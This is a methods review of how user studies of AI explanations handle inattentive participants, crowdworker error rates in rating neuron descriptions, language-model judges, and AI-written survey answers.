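### What each kind of check can reveal

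The most common attention check is an item that tells participants which answer to give. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) examined how people react when an AI declines to answer, with or without giving a reason. The researchers placed two items at random points that told participants to select "Completely agree" on a five-point scale, and removed the 1 person out of 600 who missed either. Someone who clicks at random has a 20% chance of passing one such item and a 4% chance of passing two, so a pair catches nearly all random clickers. But regular survey-takers can recognize these items while skimming, so passing shows that they read those two lines and is little evidence that they read anything else.

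A catch trial looks like the rest of the task but has an obvious answer. It is harder to recognise as a check, so passing it is better evidence that someone is doing the task. It can't show whether they are trying on the difficult cases, because a participant who answers the easy ones and guesses the rest will pass. Excluding people who fail can also bias the comparison between groups if the catch trial comes after the groups have been treated differently. *Sparks of Explainability* put a catch trial in each test session, after some participants had trained with explanations and others without, and excluded everyone who missed it.

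Comprehension questions test whether participants understood the instructions. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a study of AI advice for people who had bought or valued used cars, participants had two attempts at the questions. Twelve people failed twice and never began the main task. People who understand the instructions may still not follow them for half an hour. Bin Rawshan and colleagues fitted the answers of the 335 people who passed their comprehension check to several reasoning strategies, and for 14.2% the best fit was random guessing. The share was almost the same in the first session (14.3%) and the second (14.0%), so there was no sign that people gave up over time. The 14.2% is only a rough estimate of carelessness, because some of these people may have been trying hard with a strategy the researchers didn't model.

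Some researchers test participants' memory instead. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), participants had to choose the model's accuracy from six options after the task, and the researchers excluded the 52 people who got it wrong. Forgetting a number is weak evidence of carelessness. People who had decided to ignore the AI also had less reason to remember its accuracy, so excluding them could lead researchers to overestimate how much participants relied on the AI.

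Minimum times catch people who answer faster than anyone could read. They work best when researchers base them on reading speed or a pilot study. In the same study of accusatory judgements, the researchers instead looked for people who finished more than two standard deviations faster than average, and found none. This rule often catches nobody, because a few very slow participants make the standard deviation large. For example, *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) reported final decision times with a mean of 13.2 seconds and a standard deviation of 29.5. Two standard deviations below that mean is −45.8 seconds, so even an instant click would pass. A long time doesn't prove that a participant was paying attention, since they may have been doing something else.

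Researchers can also record when participants leave the page. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), 150 people solved logic puzzles with or without an AI's help. The researchers excluded 14 of them for leaving the screen for at least five seconds on more than three problems, but only one for failing the attention check. A browser can record that someone left, but not whether they were looking up the answer, asking a chatbot or replying to a message. It also can't detect someone who does these things on a phone.

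### An instruction hidden inside an explanation

None of these checks shows whether participants read the explanation, which matters most in a study of explanations. Spillner and colleagues tested this directly, and the result surprised them.

Prolific workers were asked to predict whether 15 students at Portuguese universities would graduate or drop out. For each student, participants saw a table of grades, fees and family background and made a first choice. They then saw an AI's suggestion and made a final choice. The AI's suggestions were correct for 11 of the 15 students. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw which facts had influenced it, shown as highlighting in the table, a bar chart or text.

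The researchers recruited the bar-chart and text groups in a second round and gave them two attention checks. One was an ordinary item in the final questionnaire that specified which answer to choose, and 8.7% failed it. The other was an instruction inside one of the AI's explanations to choose the wrong option for that student, contrary to both the data and the AI's suggestion. Of the people who passed the questionnaire check, 87% failed the one in the explanation.

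Spillner and colleagues first concluded that almost nobody had taken the task seriously. Participants had spent less than five seconds on the AI's explanation in 44.8% of cases, which seemed to support this. The researchers expected careless participants to be fast and inaccurate, so they compared accuracy with the time people took over each choice.

| Time taken | First choice correct | Final choice correct |
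|---|---|---|
| Under 2 seconds | 65.4% | 75.1% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 66.8% | 73.3% |
| 5 to 20 seconds | 63.4% | 72.7% |
| Over 20 seconds | 64.6% | 66.8% |

Fast answers were no less accurate than slow ones. Overall, participants were right 65.5% of the time before they saw the AI's suggestion and 72.3% afterwards, a significant improvement. Spillner and colleagues took these results as evidence that people who spent only a few seconds on an explanation were still trying.

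The final choices are weak evidence for this. The AI was right 73% of the time, so someone who accepted every suggestion without reading would have done about as well as the average participant. The first choices are stronger evidence, because people made them without the AI, and random clicking would have been right only half the time. But people probably decide fastest on the easiest cases, so equal accuracy doesn't mean they took equal care over fast and slow answers.

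Participants' response times and choices are better evidence that they paid attention, because people who clicked without looking would not show the same patterns. Participants took about half as long to make their final choice when the AI agreed with their first choice as when it disagreed. They took 3.2 times as long with a bar chart as with no explanation, and 4 times as long with a text explanation, so most of them were at least looking at the explanations. When the AI disagreed with them, they switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% if it was wrong.

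The hidden instruction was also in the easiest of the 15 cases. Every participant who saw it had already made the correct first choice, and the AI agreed, so they had little to gain from reading its explanation. Following the instruction also meant giving an answer they knew was wrong, so some may have noticed it and assumed the AI had made a mistake. The 87% is therefore a poor estimate of how many people ignored explanations in general.

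It seems more likely that most participants sensibly skipped an explanation they didn't need than that most were careless. But people who read an explanation only when the AI disagrees with them won't catch the cases in which they and the AI make the same mistake. Participants also followed the AI in a third of the cases in which they had been right and it was wrong, so they weren't good at using explanations even when they had a reason to read them.

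Researchers could distinguish selective reading from carelessness by putting a harmless instruction, such as "click the logo before you continue", in one randomly chosen case for each participant. If people followed it much more often when the AI disagreed with them, they were reading selectively. If nearly everyone missed it whether or not the AI agreed with them, carelessness would be more likely. Each participant should get only one such instruction, because anyone who notices it will probably read later explanations more closely than a normal user would.

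How researchers should handle participants who skip explanations depends on the research question. A company that wants to know whether adding explanations to its software will improve decisions should keep these participants in the analysis, because its users will probably skip explanations too. A researcher who wants to know whether an explanation helps people who read it needs a task that gives participants a reason to read it.

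### Why exclusion rates are poor measures of quality

Studies often report how many people they excluded, and the rates vary widely. Readers may take a low rate as a sign of good data. Two of the examples below come from *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023), which asked Mechanical Turk workers to rate how important a word had been to a model, judging by the colours of the words in a sentence. The colours were random in one experiment and came from SHAP in the other. Two more examples come from *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2026), which combined several checks.

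| Study | Reasons for exclusion | Share excluded |
|---|---|---|
| *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* | Missing either of two instructed answers | 1 of 600 (0.2%) |
| *Explanation Navigator* | Attention checks | 4 of 320 (1.3%) |
| Jacovi and colleagues, SHAP colours | Missing any of three hidden checks | 0 of 36 (0%) |
| Jacovi and colleagues, random colours | Missing any of three hidden checks | 12 of 76 (15.8%) |
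| *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* | Five reasons, mainly leaving the page | 26 of 150 (17%) |
| *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* | Slider positions, memory, repeated answers | 120 of 493 (24%) |
| Bin Rawshan and colleagues | Comprehension questions | 165 of 500 (33%) |
| *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, two experiments | Attention, consistency, comprehension and others | 40% and 30% |

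These rates are not comparable, partly because the checks measure different things. Bin Rawshan and colleagues turned away 165 people for failing questions about the task and the screen. A confusing tutorial would increase that number even if people were attentive. *Explanation Navigator* excluded four people for failing attention checks, which a confused but attentive person can pass. In the first experiment on risk preferences, the researchers excluded some people only because their screens had failed to display a language model's response.

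The number of attempts allowed also greatly affects how many careful readers fail. Suppose a quiz has four questions and a careful reader has a 95% chance of getting each one right. If participants must answer everything correctly on the first attempt, as in *Sparks of Explainability*, about 19% of careful readers will fail. If they get a second attempt, and their mistakes are independent, only about 3% will fail.

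The number of failures that researchers allow also affects which participants are excluded. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* included only people who passed all five attention checks. If careful participants have a 2% chance of failing each check, this rule excludes nearly 10% of them. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) used a more lenient rule, excluding the 22 people who failed more than one attention or memory check. With five checks, that rule would exclude only about 0.4% of careful participants, but it would also let more careless ones through.

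A very lenient rule may exclude nobody. For the first experiment in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026), the researchers planned to exclude only people who failed an attention check and also got all three memory questions wrong. None of the 481 participants did both. In the next five experiments, either failure was enough, and the researchers excluded 10 of 1,083 participants. The increase was probably due to the stricter rule rather than less careful participants.

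Reported counts may also leave out people whom researchers had already filtered out. In the study of AI refusals, researchers used Prolific's controls to reject submissions that were exceptionally fast or looked AI-generated. Jacovi and colleagues admitted only workers with at least 5,000 accepted tasks and an approval rate of at least 95%.

The same type of check can exclude different proportions of participants. Jacovi and colleagues used the same platform, entry requirements and type of check in two experiments, but excluded 12 of 76 people in one and none of 36 in the other. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time. Random colours may have made the task seem pointless, or a different mix of workers may have been online.

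Checks sometimes flag people who are paying attention. In *CoWriter* (2026), a study of writing with AI assistants, one of the 14 participants gave the same wrong answer to the same check after both sessions. But this person had written detailed instructions for the AI, put personal anecdotes into both documents and accurately recalled the two sessions in an interview. The researchers reasonably concluded that the participant tended to agree with questionnaire items, and kept this person in the main analysis.

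A low exclusion rate can therefore mean careful participants, lenient rules or easy checks. Even when the rate is high, some of the remaining participants can be careless, like the 14.2% whose answers best fitted random guessing. The number of careless participants who remain would be more useful, but checks can't measure it directly.

### Results with and without the excluded participants

Researchers can find out whether their exclusions matter by analysing the data with and without the excluded participants. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) is a good example because so many of its participants failed a check.

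In one study, 128 Prolific workers saw seven visual explanations of AI models, including a saliency map and two SHAP charts, each with and without a text in which a language model explained the picture. They rated how well they understood the AI model and how much they trusted its prediction. The text raised understanding ratings by 0.35 points on a five-point scale and trust ratings by 0.26.

Of the 128 participants, 53 (41.4%) failed at least one of three checks. When Truss and colleagues excluded them, the gains were 0.38 for understanding and 0.28 for trust, almost the same as for all 128. In an earlier run with 63 people, 22 failed a check. Excluding them left the gain in understanding at 0.43 and lowered the gain in trust from 0.30 to 0.27.

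If the 53 people who failed had rated at random, their average gain in understanding would have been about zero, and the average across all 128 people would have been only about 0.22 points (0.38 × 75/128). The actual average was 0.35, which implies that the 53 gained about 0.32 points, nearly as much as the 0.38 gained by those who passed. Most of them were therefore probably reading the material.

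One of the checks may have been faulty. When asked whether 2010 came after 1990, 41 people answered incorrectly, while only 10 misjudged whether 6 + 19 = 15. Of those 41, 27 passed both other checks, and the group's median time was close to everyone else's (14.5 minutes, compared with 15.2). Truss and colleagues could not reconstruct the answer options from their data, so they couldn't rule out that the wrong option was marked as correct. But people who failed this check were also more likely to fail the other two, so it did detect some carelessness. The researchers had planned to keep everyone in the main analysis, so a faulty check would not have affected its results.

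The experiment's design also made exclusions less important. Each participant gave ratings both with and without the text, so excluding someone removed them from both conditions. In a study with separate groups, exclusions can leave one group with more careful people than the other.

Truss and colleagues also compared separate groups, using only the first half of each session, when half of the participants had the text and half did not. The exclusions mattered more in this comparison. The estimated effect on trust was 0.10 for all participants (p = 0.40) and 0.28 for those who passed all the checks (p = 0.055). Neither estimate is statistically significant, but a researcher who had run only this half of the experiment could have described the effect on trust as almost zero or as nearly significant, depending on the exclusions. The effect on understanding was significant with and without the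 exclusions.

Results for explanations have also changed when researchers excluded individual answers. In the speed-dating experiments by Ahn and colleagues, the findings about trust depended on which answers were dropped because the participant's first estimate was close to the AI's. When the two estimates are close, a tiny adjustment can produce an extreme weight of advice. Someone who starts at 58%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and ends at 62% has a weight of 2, so the average depends on how many such cases the researchers keep. Rules for dropping answers therefore need as much justification as rules for dropping people, even when the answers are dropped for reasons unrelated to inattention.

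Excluding inattentive participants seems to change conclusions less often than researchers might fear. Truss and colleagues found this, and so did Lundmark and colleagues, whose experiments led to the same conclusions after they dropped 40% of the data. But these are only a few studies, and most explanation experiments report results only after exclusions, so nobody can say how often excluding participants changes the conclusions.

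### Data quality on different platforms

Better recruitment can reduce the need for exclusions. In *Data Quality in Online Human-Subjects Research*, Douglas, Ewell and Brauer (2023) compared participants from Mechanical Turk, Prolific, the survey company Qualtrics, a university student pool, and CloudResearch, a service that vets online workers. People from Prolific and CloudResearch were more likely to pass attention checks, follow instructions, give meaningful answers, remember what they had read, and work slowly enough to have read every item.

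Douglas and colleagues then divided what they had paid on each platform by the number of people who gave high-quality data. The result was $1.90 on Prolific, $2.00 on CloudResearch, $4.36 on Mechanical Turk and $8.17 on Qualtrics. A platform with a low price per participant can therefore be expensive if researchers have to discard many participants' data.

This comparison is a good reason to prefer Prolific or CloudResearch to unfiltered Mechanical Turk, but it is more than three years old. Platforms change their vetting, workers move between them, and the spread of AI-written answers has created problems that the checks used in 2023 could not detect. Entry requirements also matter, since Mechanical Turk workers with 5,000 accepted tasks, like those Jacovi and colleagues recruited, may be quite different from unscreened workers.

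Failure rates also vary widely within a platform. On Prolific, 0.2% of participants failed instructed-answer items in the study of AI refusals, compared with 8.7% in the study of student dropouts. Most participants in Spillner and colleagues' study, also on Prolific, missed or ignored the hidden instruction, which suggests that even good survey-takers don't necessarily read explanations.

Whether the platform changes the effect of explanations matters more for interpretability research, but there is much less evidence on it. Ahn and colleagues ran nearly the same experiment on Mechanical Turk and Prolific and got broadly similar results for both explanations and feedback. A difference in attention-check pass rates therefore doesn't always lead to a noticeable difference in the measured effects, though one pair of experiments can't show that it never does.

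### Fixing exclusion rules in advance

Because many exclusion rules are defensible, researchers who choose one after seeing the results may pick the one that gives the answer they hoped for, perhaps without realising it. If an explanation has no effect and a researcher tries five independent analyses, the chance that at least one is significant at the 0.05 level is 23%. Different exclusion rules applied to the same data give similar results, so the real risk is lower, but still above 5%.

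Researchers can preregister their exclusion rules, which means publishing them in a dated plan before collecting data, so that they don't have to decide whom to exclude afterward. In the used-car study, one participant failed a single attention item, and the researchers kept this person because the plan allowed one failure.

*CoWriter* shows why the decision to keep or exclude one participant can matter. The participant who failed the check twice rated the mental effort of using the proactive assistant at 1.00 out of 7 and the ordinary one at 6.25. In a sample of 14, that 5.25-point difference adds 0.375 points to the average difference between the systems. There were good reasons to keep this participant, but readers should also be able to see the result with this person excluded.

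A preregistered exclusion rule can still be a bad one, as in the experiment that excluded none of its 481 participants. The researchers handled this well by reporting that the rule had excluded nobody and changing it only for later experiments. Pilot studies can reveal such problems earlier, along with faulty questions like the one about 1990 and 2010.

Researchers can also register more than one rule. In *Double-Edged Sword of Mediated Visibility* (2026), an experiment on how people judge the competence of congresswomen, participants had to pass an audio check before random assignment, and 3,845 people completed the experiment. The researchers registered three versions of the sample:

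- the 3,601 people who passed an attention check, for the main analysis
- all 3,845
- the 3,594 who passed the attention check and had also passed the audio check at the first attempt

An explanation study could do the same with little extra work. The researchers should also report how many people they excluded from each group, and why. The study of logic puzzles ended with 42, 43 and 39 people in its three groups after 26 exclusions. If the groups started out equal, the researchers excluded 8, 7 and 11 people respectively. Readers would need the reasons for each group to judge whether AI help affected who stayed in the sample.

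## Error rates of crowdworkers who rate descriptions of neurons

Researchers can deal with wrong answers by excluding careless participants. They can also measure how often people answer wrongly and allow for it in their calculations. They have done this in detail for the task of judging descriptions of neurons, because some of its questions have known answers, such as whether a photograph shows a goat.

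Software can describe every neuron in a network that classifies photographs. It might describe one neuron as "Alpine ibex" (a wild mountain goat), for example, and crowdworkers then judge whether the description fits. Researchers use these judgments to learn whether a photograph contains an ibex, so disagreement between workers is mostly a nuisance. In the study by Zimmermann and colleagues, by contrast, people predicted activations from example images, and the result was how well they did.

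### Why the strongest images are not enough

Researchers have often shown workers only the images that activate a neuron most. In *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024) gave Mechanical Turk workers the top ten images for each neuron and four descriptions, each from a different method. Workers rated the descriptions from 1 to 5 and chose the best one. The researchers' own method, Describe-and-Dissect, averaged 4.15 on ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, while an older method, CLIP-Dissect, averaged 3.67.

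Workers who see only the ten images that activate a neuron most strongly can't tell whether a description also fits images that don't activate it. Suppose a neuron responds only to ibexes, which appear in 50 of 50,000 photographs. "Animals" fits the top ten images just as well as "Alpine ibex" does, but if 20,000 of the photographs show animals, 19,950 of them don't activate the neuron. Descriptions can also be too narrow. If the neuron responds to all goats but most strongly to ibexes, "Alpine ibex" will fit the top ten images but not most of the other images that activate the neuron.

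*Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested descriptions against the whole range of activations. Workers said whether each photograph contained the thing described, and the researchers calculated the correlation between these answers and the neuron's activation. A correlation of 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation. If the ibex neuron is either fully active or silent and the workers make no mistakes, "Alpine ibex" scores 1 and "animals" scores about 0.04.

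This is a much better test, but it needs far more judgements. Workers looked at 15 photographs per task and selected the ones that fitted the description. Each task cost 6 cents, including a 1-cent fee to the platform, so one judgement cost 0.4 cents. Testing one description of one neuron with three judgements of each of 50,000 photographs would cost $600.

### How a 23% error rate hides a rare concept

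Oikarinen and colleagues measured workers' mistakes on ten ResNet-50 neurons, with 600 photographs per neuron and nine workers per photograph. They compared the workers' answers with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into classes, and estimated that workers were wrong about 23% of the time.

The workers were all based in the United States and experienced, with more than 10,000 accepted tasks and an approval rate above 98%. But they earned 5 cents for a task that the researchers expected to take 15 seconds, or one second per photograph. A worker who took time to look up an unfamiliar animal, such as an ibex, would have earned well below the intended $12 an hour. Errors in ImageNet's labels may also explain some of the apparent mistakes, though the researchers tried to limit this problem by choosing classes that seemed less ambiguous.

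An error rate of 23% does the most damage when the concept is rare. If workers err equally often on every photograph, they will correctly select about 38 of the 50 ibexes and wrongly select about 11,500 other photographs. Even if the neuron responds to ibexes and nothing else, the expected correlation between its activation and one worker's answers is only

(1 − 2e) × √[p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q))]

where e is the error rate, p is the share of photographs that contain the concept, and q is the share that workers select. For a concept in half of the photographs, this gives 0.54. For the ibex it gives 0.04, so the perfect description scores no better than "animals" did with perfect workers.

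Even with a majority vote, the ibex's correlation stays low. With three workers per photograph, the error rate falls to 13%, but the correlation rises only to 0.07. With nine workers, the error rate is 3.5% and the correlation is 0.16. Real results should be somewhat better, since few people would mistake a teapot for an ibex. Most real errors probably involve other goats and similar animals, which are a small part of the collection.

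### Choosing which photographs to show

To avoid the cost of judging every photograph, Oikarinen and colleagues used importance sampling, which picks the photographs that matter most to the correlation, mainly those that contain the concept and strongly activate the neuron. A random sample of 180 photographs would have only about a 16% chance of containing even one ibex.

The researchers don't know in advance which photographs contain the concept, so they estimate this roughly with SigLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text. They subtract the average from both this estimate and the neuron's activation, then multiply the two results. They distribute four fifths of the selection probability in proportion to the absolute value of this product and spread the rest evenly, so that every photograph has some chance of being selected.

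The sample then contains far too many ibexes, so the calculation has to correct for this. A photograph that was 100 times as likely to be chosen as in a random draw counts one hundredth as much. With this method, the researchers needed about one thirteenth as many photographs for the same accuracy.

Importance sampling saves the most human work on concepts that SigLIP already recognises, where a model could have done much of that work itself. In a simulation with 180 photographs per neuron and no worker errors, it reduced the average relative error in the correlation from 68% to 9% for the 1,059 neurons whose concepts SigLIP could recognise almost perfectly. For 217 neurons whose concepts SigLIP could barely recognise, the error hardly changed (27.1% with random sampling and 26.8% with importance sampling).

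### Combining three answers about one photograph

A majority vote treats two "yes" answers out of three as a "yes", however unlikely the concept was to begin with, whereas Bayes' rule takes that prior probability into account. At an error rate of 23%, a worker says "yes" 77% of the time if the concept is present and 23% of the time if it is absent. Each "yes" multiplies the odds that the concept is present by 0.77/0.23, or about 3.35, and each "no" divides them by the same number.

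Suppose the concept has a 5% chance of being in a photograph before anyone votes, the value Oikarinen and colleagues assumed when they didn't use SigLIP. The odds are 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. Three "yes" votes multiply the odds by 37.5 to 1.97, which is a probability of 66%. If one of the three workers says "no", the probability is only 15%. The table also covers two other starting probabilities.

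| "Yes" votes | Majority vote | Starting at 1% | Starting at 5% | Starting at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | Yes | 27% | 66% | 98% |
| 2 of 3 | Yes | 3% | 15% | 83% |
| 1 of 3 | No | 0.3% | 1.5% | 31% |
| 0 of 3 | No | 0.03% | 0.1% | 4% |

The researchers use these probabilities directly in the correlation, so a photograph with a 15% probability of containing an ibex counts as 0.15, whereas a majority vote would count it as 1. They can also use SigLIP to set a separate starting probability for each photograph. Two "yes" votes then result in a much higher probability for a photograph that SigLIP scores as likely to contain an ibex than for one that it scores as likely to contain a teapot.

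Combining answers in this way reduced the number of ratings needed per photograph by a factor of about 3. This method and importance sampling together made the evaluation about 40 times cheaper. The main study covered 1,000 descriptions, and three workers rated each of the 180 photographs per description. It cost $2,160, while random sampling with majority votes would have cost roughly $90,000 for the same accuracy.

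### When workers make the same mistake

The calculation assumes that errors are random, independent and equally common everywhere. But workers may miss a concept more often than they falsely report it, because they have to click on a photograph to say "yes" but can say "no" by doing nothing. Suppose they miss 40% of ibexes but wrongly select only 5% of other photographs. If half of the test photographs show an ibex, their average error rate is 22.5%, almost the same as before. But two "yes" votes out of three raise a 5% starting probability to 76% instead of 15%.

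Shared misunderstandings are harder to correct. If every worker thinks that any goat with long horns is an ibex, three "yes" votes contain no more information than one. In the extreme case where all workers always make the same mistakes, the correct probability after three "yes" votes is 15%, but the formula gives 66%. After nine "yes" votes, the correct probability is still 15%, but the formula gives 99.96%. Hiring more workers makes this problem worse, because the formula gives more extreme probabilities that are no more accurate.

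The workers' agreement with one another suggests that some of them made the same errors. Oikarinen and colleagues report a Fleiss's kappa of 0.395 in the test with known labels, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If workers had erred independently on 23% of judgements, whatever the photograph, kappa could not have been higher than 0.29 (the square of 1 − 2 × 0.23). Many workers probably gave the same wrong answer to difficult photographs, or agreed on a right answer where ImageNet's label was wrong. Different rates of misses and false reports could also have raised kappa.

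The researchers tried a more flexible calculation that gave each combination of photograph and description its own error rate. It did slightly worse than the simple one, possibly because nine answers are too few to estimate an error rate for a single photograph. The simple assumption therefore seems good enough for these ten neurons, even though it isn't quite true. But the researchers had picked fairly unambiguous classes, and shared misunderstandings are probably more common when descriptions are vague or technical.

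More careful raters can do much better. Three of the researchers rated a sample of the same material and reached a kappa of 0.774, which would mean an error rate of at most 6% if their errors were independent. They knew the subject better and probably tried harder than workers paid for one second per photograph. Combining votes does not help when every worker lacks the knowledge needed to judge a description. Oikarinen and colleagues warn that crowdworkers may favour simple descriptions over accurate ones that require specialist knowledge, and that researchers may need domain experts for these.

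### Discarding inconsistent answers

Bai and colleagues dealt with noise by discarding any response in which the description a worker chose as best was not among those the same worker had rated highest. They kept 1,744 of 2,400 responses for ResNet-50 (73%) and 443 of 600 for the smaller ResNet-18 (74%).

This rule catches fewer careless workers than it seems to. Someone who rates four descriptions at random and then picks a favourite at random has a 36% chance of passing, and someone who gives all four the same rating always passes. If random clicking caused all 656 failures for ResNet-50, there were about 1,025 random responses, and the roughly 370 that passed would make up a fifth of the responses the researchers kept.

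Every worker rated all four methods, so all four lost the same raters, but the exclusions could still exaggerate the differences between the methods. A careful worker is most likely to be inconsistent when two descriptions are almost equally good, so the rule tends to remove ratings of such pairs and keep ratings of pairs where one description is clearly better. The Bayesian calculation instead keeps every answer and weights it based on the measured error rate. It requires some questions with known answers, which Bai and colleagues didn't have for the neurons they studied.

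They did consider using MILANNOTATIONS, a dataset of neuron descriptions written by people, as a source of correct answers. But describing every neuron with the word "depictions" scored better on it than any of the real methods. They attributed this to noise and disagreement among the annotators, and concluded that the dataset was too unreliable for comparing methods.

### Which description method won

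Oikarinen and colleagues compared five methods on 100 neurons from each of two image classifiers with different designs, ResNet-50 and ViT-B-16. The table shows average correlations under three ways of combining the same workers' answers.

| Method | ResNet-50, majority | ResNet-50, 5% start | ResNet-50, SigLIP start | ViT, majority | ViT, 5% start | ViT, SigLIP start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
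| Linear Explanations | 0.122 | 0.126 | 0.180 | 0.121 | 0.102 | 0.245 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.098 | 0.102 | 0.136 | 0.104 | 0.093 | 0.157 |
| INVERT | 0.098 | 0.098 | 0.147 | 0.075 | 0.064 | 0.117 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.118 | 0.083 | 0.069 | 0.090 |
| MAIA | 0.083 | 0.088 | 0.099 | 0.072 | 0.056 | 0.126 |

Linear Explanations came first every time. The researchers think this is because it was the only method designed to explain the full range of activations. However, its lead over CLIP-Dissect was significant for both networks with SigLIP's starting probabilities, but for neither with the uniform 5% (p = 0.06 and p = 0.43).

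Using SigLIP may have biased the evaluation towards the winner, Linear Explanations. The tested version of that method uses a SigLIP model to find its descriptions, so it tends to choose concepts that SigLIP associates with the neuron's activation. If the evaluation takes its starting probabilities from a similar model, it may repeat the same mistakes. On ViT, SigLIP's starting probabilities increased the lead over CLIP-Dissect from 0.008 to 0.088. Replacing SigLIP with its successor, SigLIP 2, gave similar results, but the two models may well share some errors. Two of the researchers, Oikarinen and Weng, had developed both methods.

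The order of the other methods depended more on how the researchers handled noise. MAIA, which uses a language model to run experiments on neurons, ranked last on ViT under two of the calculations and third under the other. All the scores are low. Even a correlation of 0.245 means the description accounts for only about 6% of the variation in a neuron's activation. A few neurons were much easier to describe, including one in ViT that seemed to respond only to ibexes and mountain goats and had a correlation above 0.5.

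Describe-and-Dissect easily beat CLIP-Dissect in the earlier study, where workers saw only the top ten images, but was about level with it or behind it across the whole range of activations. Both studies used Mechanical Turk workers with the same entry requirements, so the type of participant is unlikely to explain the change. The different question is a more likely cause, although the later study also used a different language model for Describe-and-Dissect and tested only one late layer of ResNet-50 instead of four.

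### Models as raters

Oikarinen and colleagues also tested how well SigLIP rates descriptions by itself. On the ten neurons with known labels, it was as accurate as about 800 human judgements per description. The main study paid for only 540, so workers' answers alone would probably have been less accurate than SigLIP. Combining the two was better than using either alone at this budget, and the researchers recommend purely human ratings only above about 1,000 judgements per description. These thresholds come from ordinary ImageNet classes, which SigLIP recognises well, so they could be quite different for unusual concepts.

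Replacing human raters is even more tempting when the model being studied is a language model. Sparse autoencoders, which the teams searching for a hidden objective used, can each produce millions of parts, called features, and *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* points out that people can't interpret them all by hand. In a method from the research group EleutherAI, a language model reads a description of a feature and several passages, then predicts which passages activate the feature. Some passages are drawn from across the range of activations, and others are random ones that don't activate the feature at all.

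Other automated tests reintroduce the problem with top images. In *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), GPT-4o judged each description on ten strongly activating examples and 15 random ones. Random examples rarely include the near misses that would show that a description is too broad. Suppose a feature responds only to goats, its description says "animals", and 1% of random passages mention an animal. There is an 86% chance that none of the 15 random examples mentions one, in which case the description gets a perfect score.

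Researchers can check the language model's answers in these tests because they know which passages activated the feature. They could also check the descriptions GPT-5 wrote in *SAGE* (2025), which they scored by how well they predicted activations on new text. Some recent evaluations only compare one description with another. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), GPT-4.1-mini rated how similar each new description was to an existing one. The judge in *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) had to accept a description if it was broader or narrower than the reference, so "animals" would count as a match for "Alpine ibex". High scores on such tests show that two descriptions are related, but the reference may be wrong.

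There is less evidence on how well these judges agree with people. *From Input to Output* (2026) asked two people to rate explanations of 40 features. The system's scores, which relied partly on a language model's judgement, had rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.78 with the two people's ratings. The system gave the same pass-or-fail verdict as one person in 95% of cases and as the other in 92.5%, about as often as the two people agreed with each other (92.5%).

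These results are good, but the sample is small. An agreement of 37 out of 40 has a 95% confidence interval from about 80% to 97%. Raters will also often agree by chance if nearly every explanation passes. For example, two raters who each passed 90% of explanations at random would agree 82% of the time. The rank correlations are more convincing because they don't depend on the pass mark.

When the researchers had a second language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, repeat DeepSeek-V4-Pro's judgements on 250 features, the two models agreed on 87% of pass decisions for one type of score and 80% for another. Whether a description method passes could therefore depend partly on which model judges it, much as noisy ratings from crowdworkers could change its score.

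Language models make sense as raters of whether a description is accurate, since accuracy doesn't depend on who reads it. They can't show whether people understand the description or can use it to predict the neuron's activity. *AutoPsych*, a proposal for automating perception experiments, adds that language-model raters can only handle concepts people can put into words, and still calls experiments with people the gold standard. A team that relies on an automated judge could have people check a random sample of its decisions. Estimating an agreement rate of around 92% to within 3 percentage points would require checking about 300 features.

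## AI-written answers and automated respondents

Researchers running an online user study may believe they are measuring people when some of the answers come from an AI. This differs from studies in which researchers knowingly ask a language model to rate neuron descriptions.

A participant may paste some of a study's questions into a chatbot and submit its answers, or a program may complete the whole study by itself. Before paying for a study, researchers also simulate participants to predict how people would respond. Simulations are easier to deal with because researchers know which answers are simulated and can compare them with people's answers.

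### How AI answers change the measured effect

AI-written answers harm any survey of opinions, but they cause a special problem in a study of explanations, which should measure what people understand from an explanation. If participants give the explanation to a chatbot, the study instead measures what another model extracts from it. For example, a table of 40 signed scores might confuse nearly everyone, yet a language model could add them up and give the right answer.

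If a share s of participants submit AI answers, the measured effect is

(1 − s) × effect on people + s × effect on the AI

Random clicking can only shrink the measured effect of an explanation, but AI answers can also enlarge it. Suppose an explanation raises people's accuracy by 8 points and a chatbot's accuracy by 40. If 10% of participants click at random, the measured effect is 7.2 points, but if 10% use the chatbot, it is 11.2. With 10% using the chatbot, the study will show a gain of 4 points even if the explanation doesn't help people at all.

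Attention checks can increase the share of automated respondents in a sample. If 70 of 100 participants are careful, 20 are careless and 10 are automated, a check that removes only the careless ones raises the automated share from 10% to 12.5%.

The groups may also differ in how often they use AI. A written explanation is easier to paste into a chatbot than a coloured map, and a long one gives people more reason to want help. Suppose people are right 65% of the time and a chatbot is right 90% of the time, with or without the explanation. If 5% of participants use the chatbot without the explanation and 15% use it with the explanation, the explanation will seem to raise accuracy by 2.5 percentage points. Dropping suspected AI users afterwards could introduce post-treatment bias.

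### People who use chatbots for some answers

NORC's *Fraudulent respondents and bots in nonprobability surveys* (2026) reports that in one survey of people who take online studies, 34% said they had used language models to help with open-ended questions. This is a share of people, not of answers, and it is weak evidence about tasks such as forward simulation, where participants only choose a label.

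In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin ran a survey about drones for *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) and recorded what participants typed, copied and pasted. They suspected AI use if a participant's copying and pasting was consistent with it or if the participant admitted it.

| Group | Participants | Suspected of using AI |
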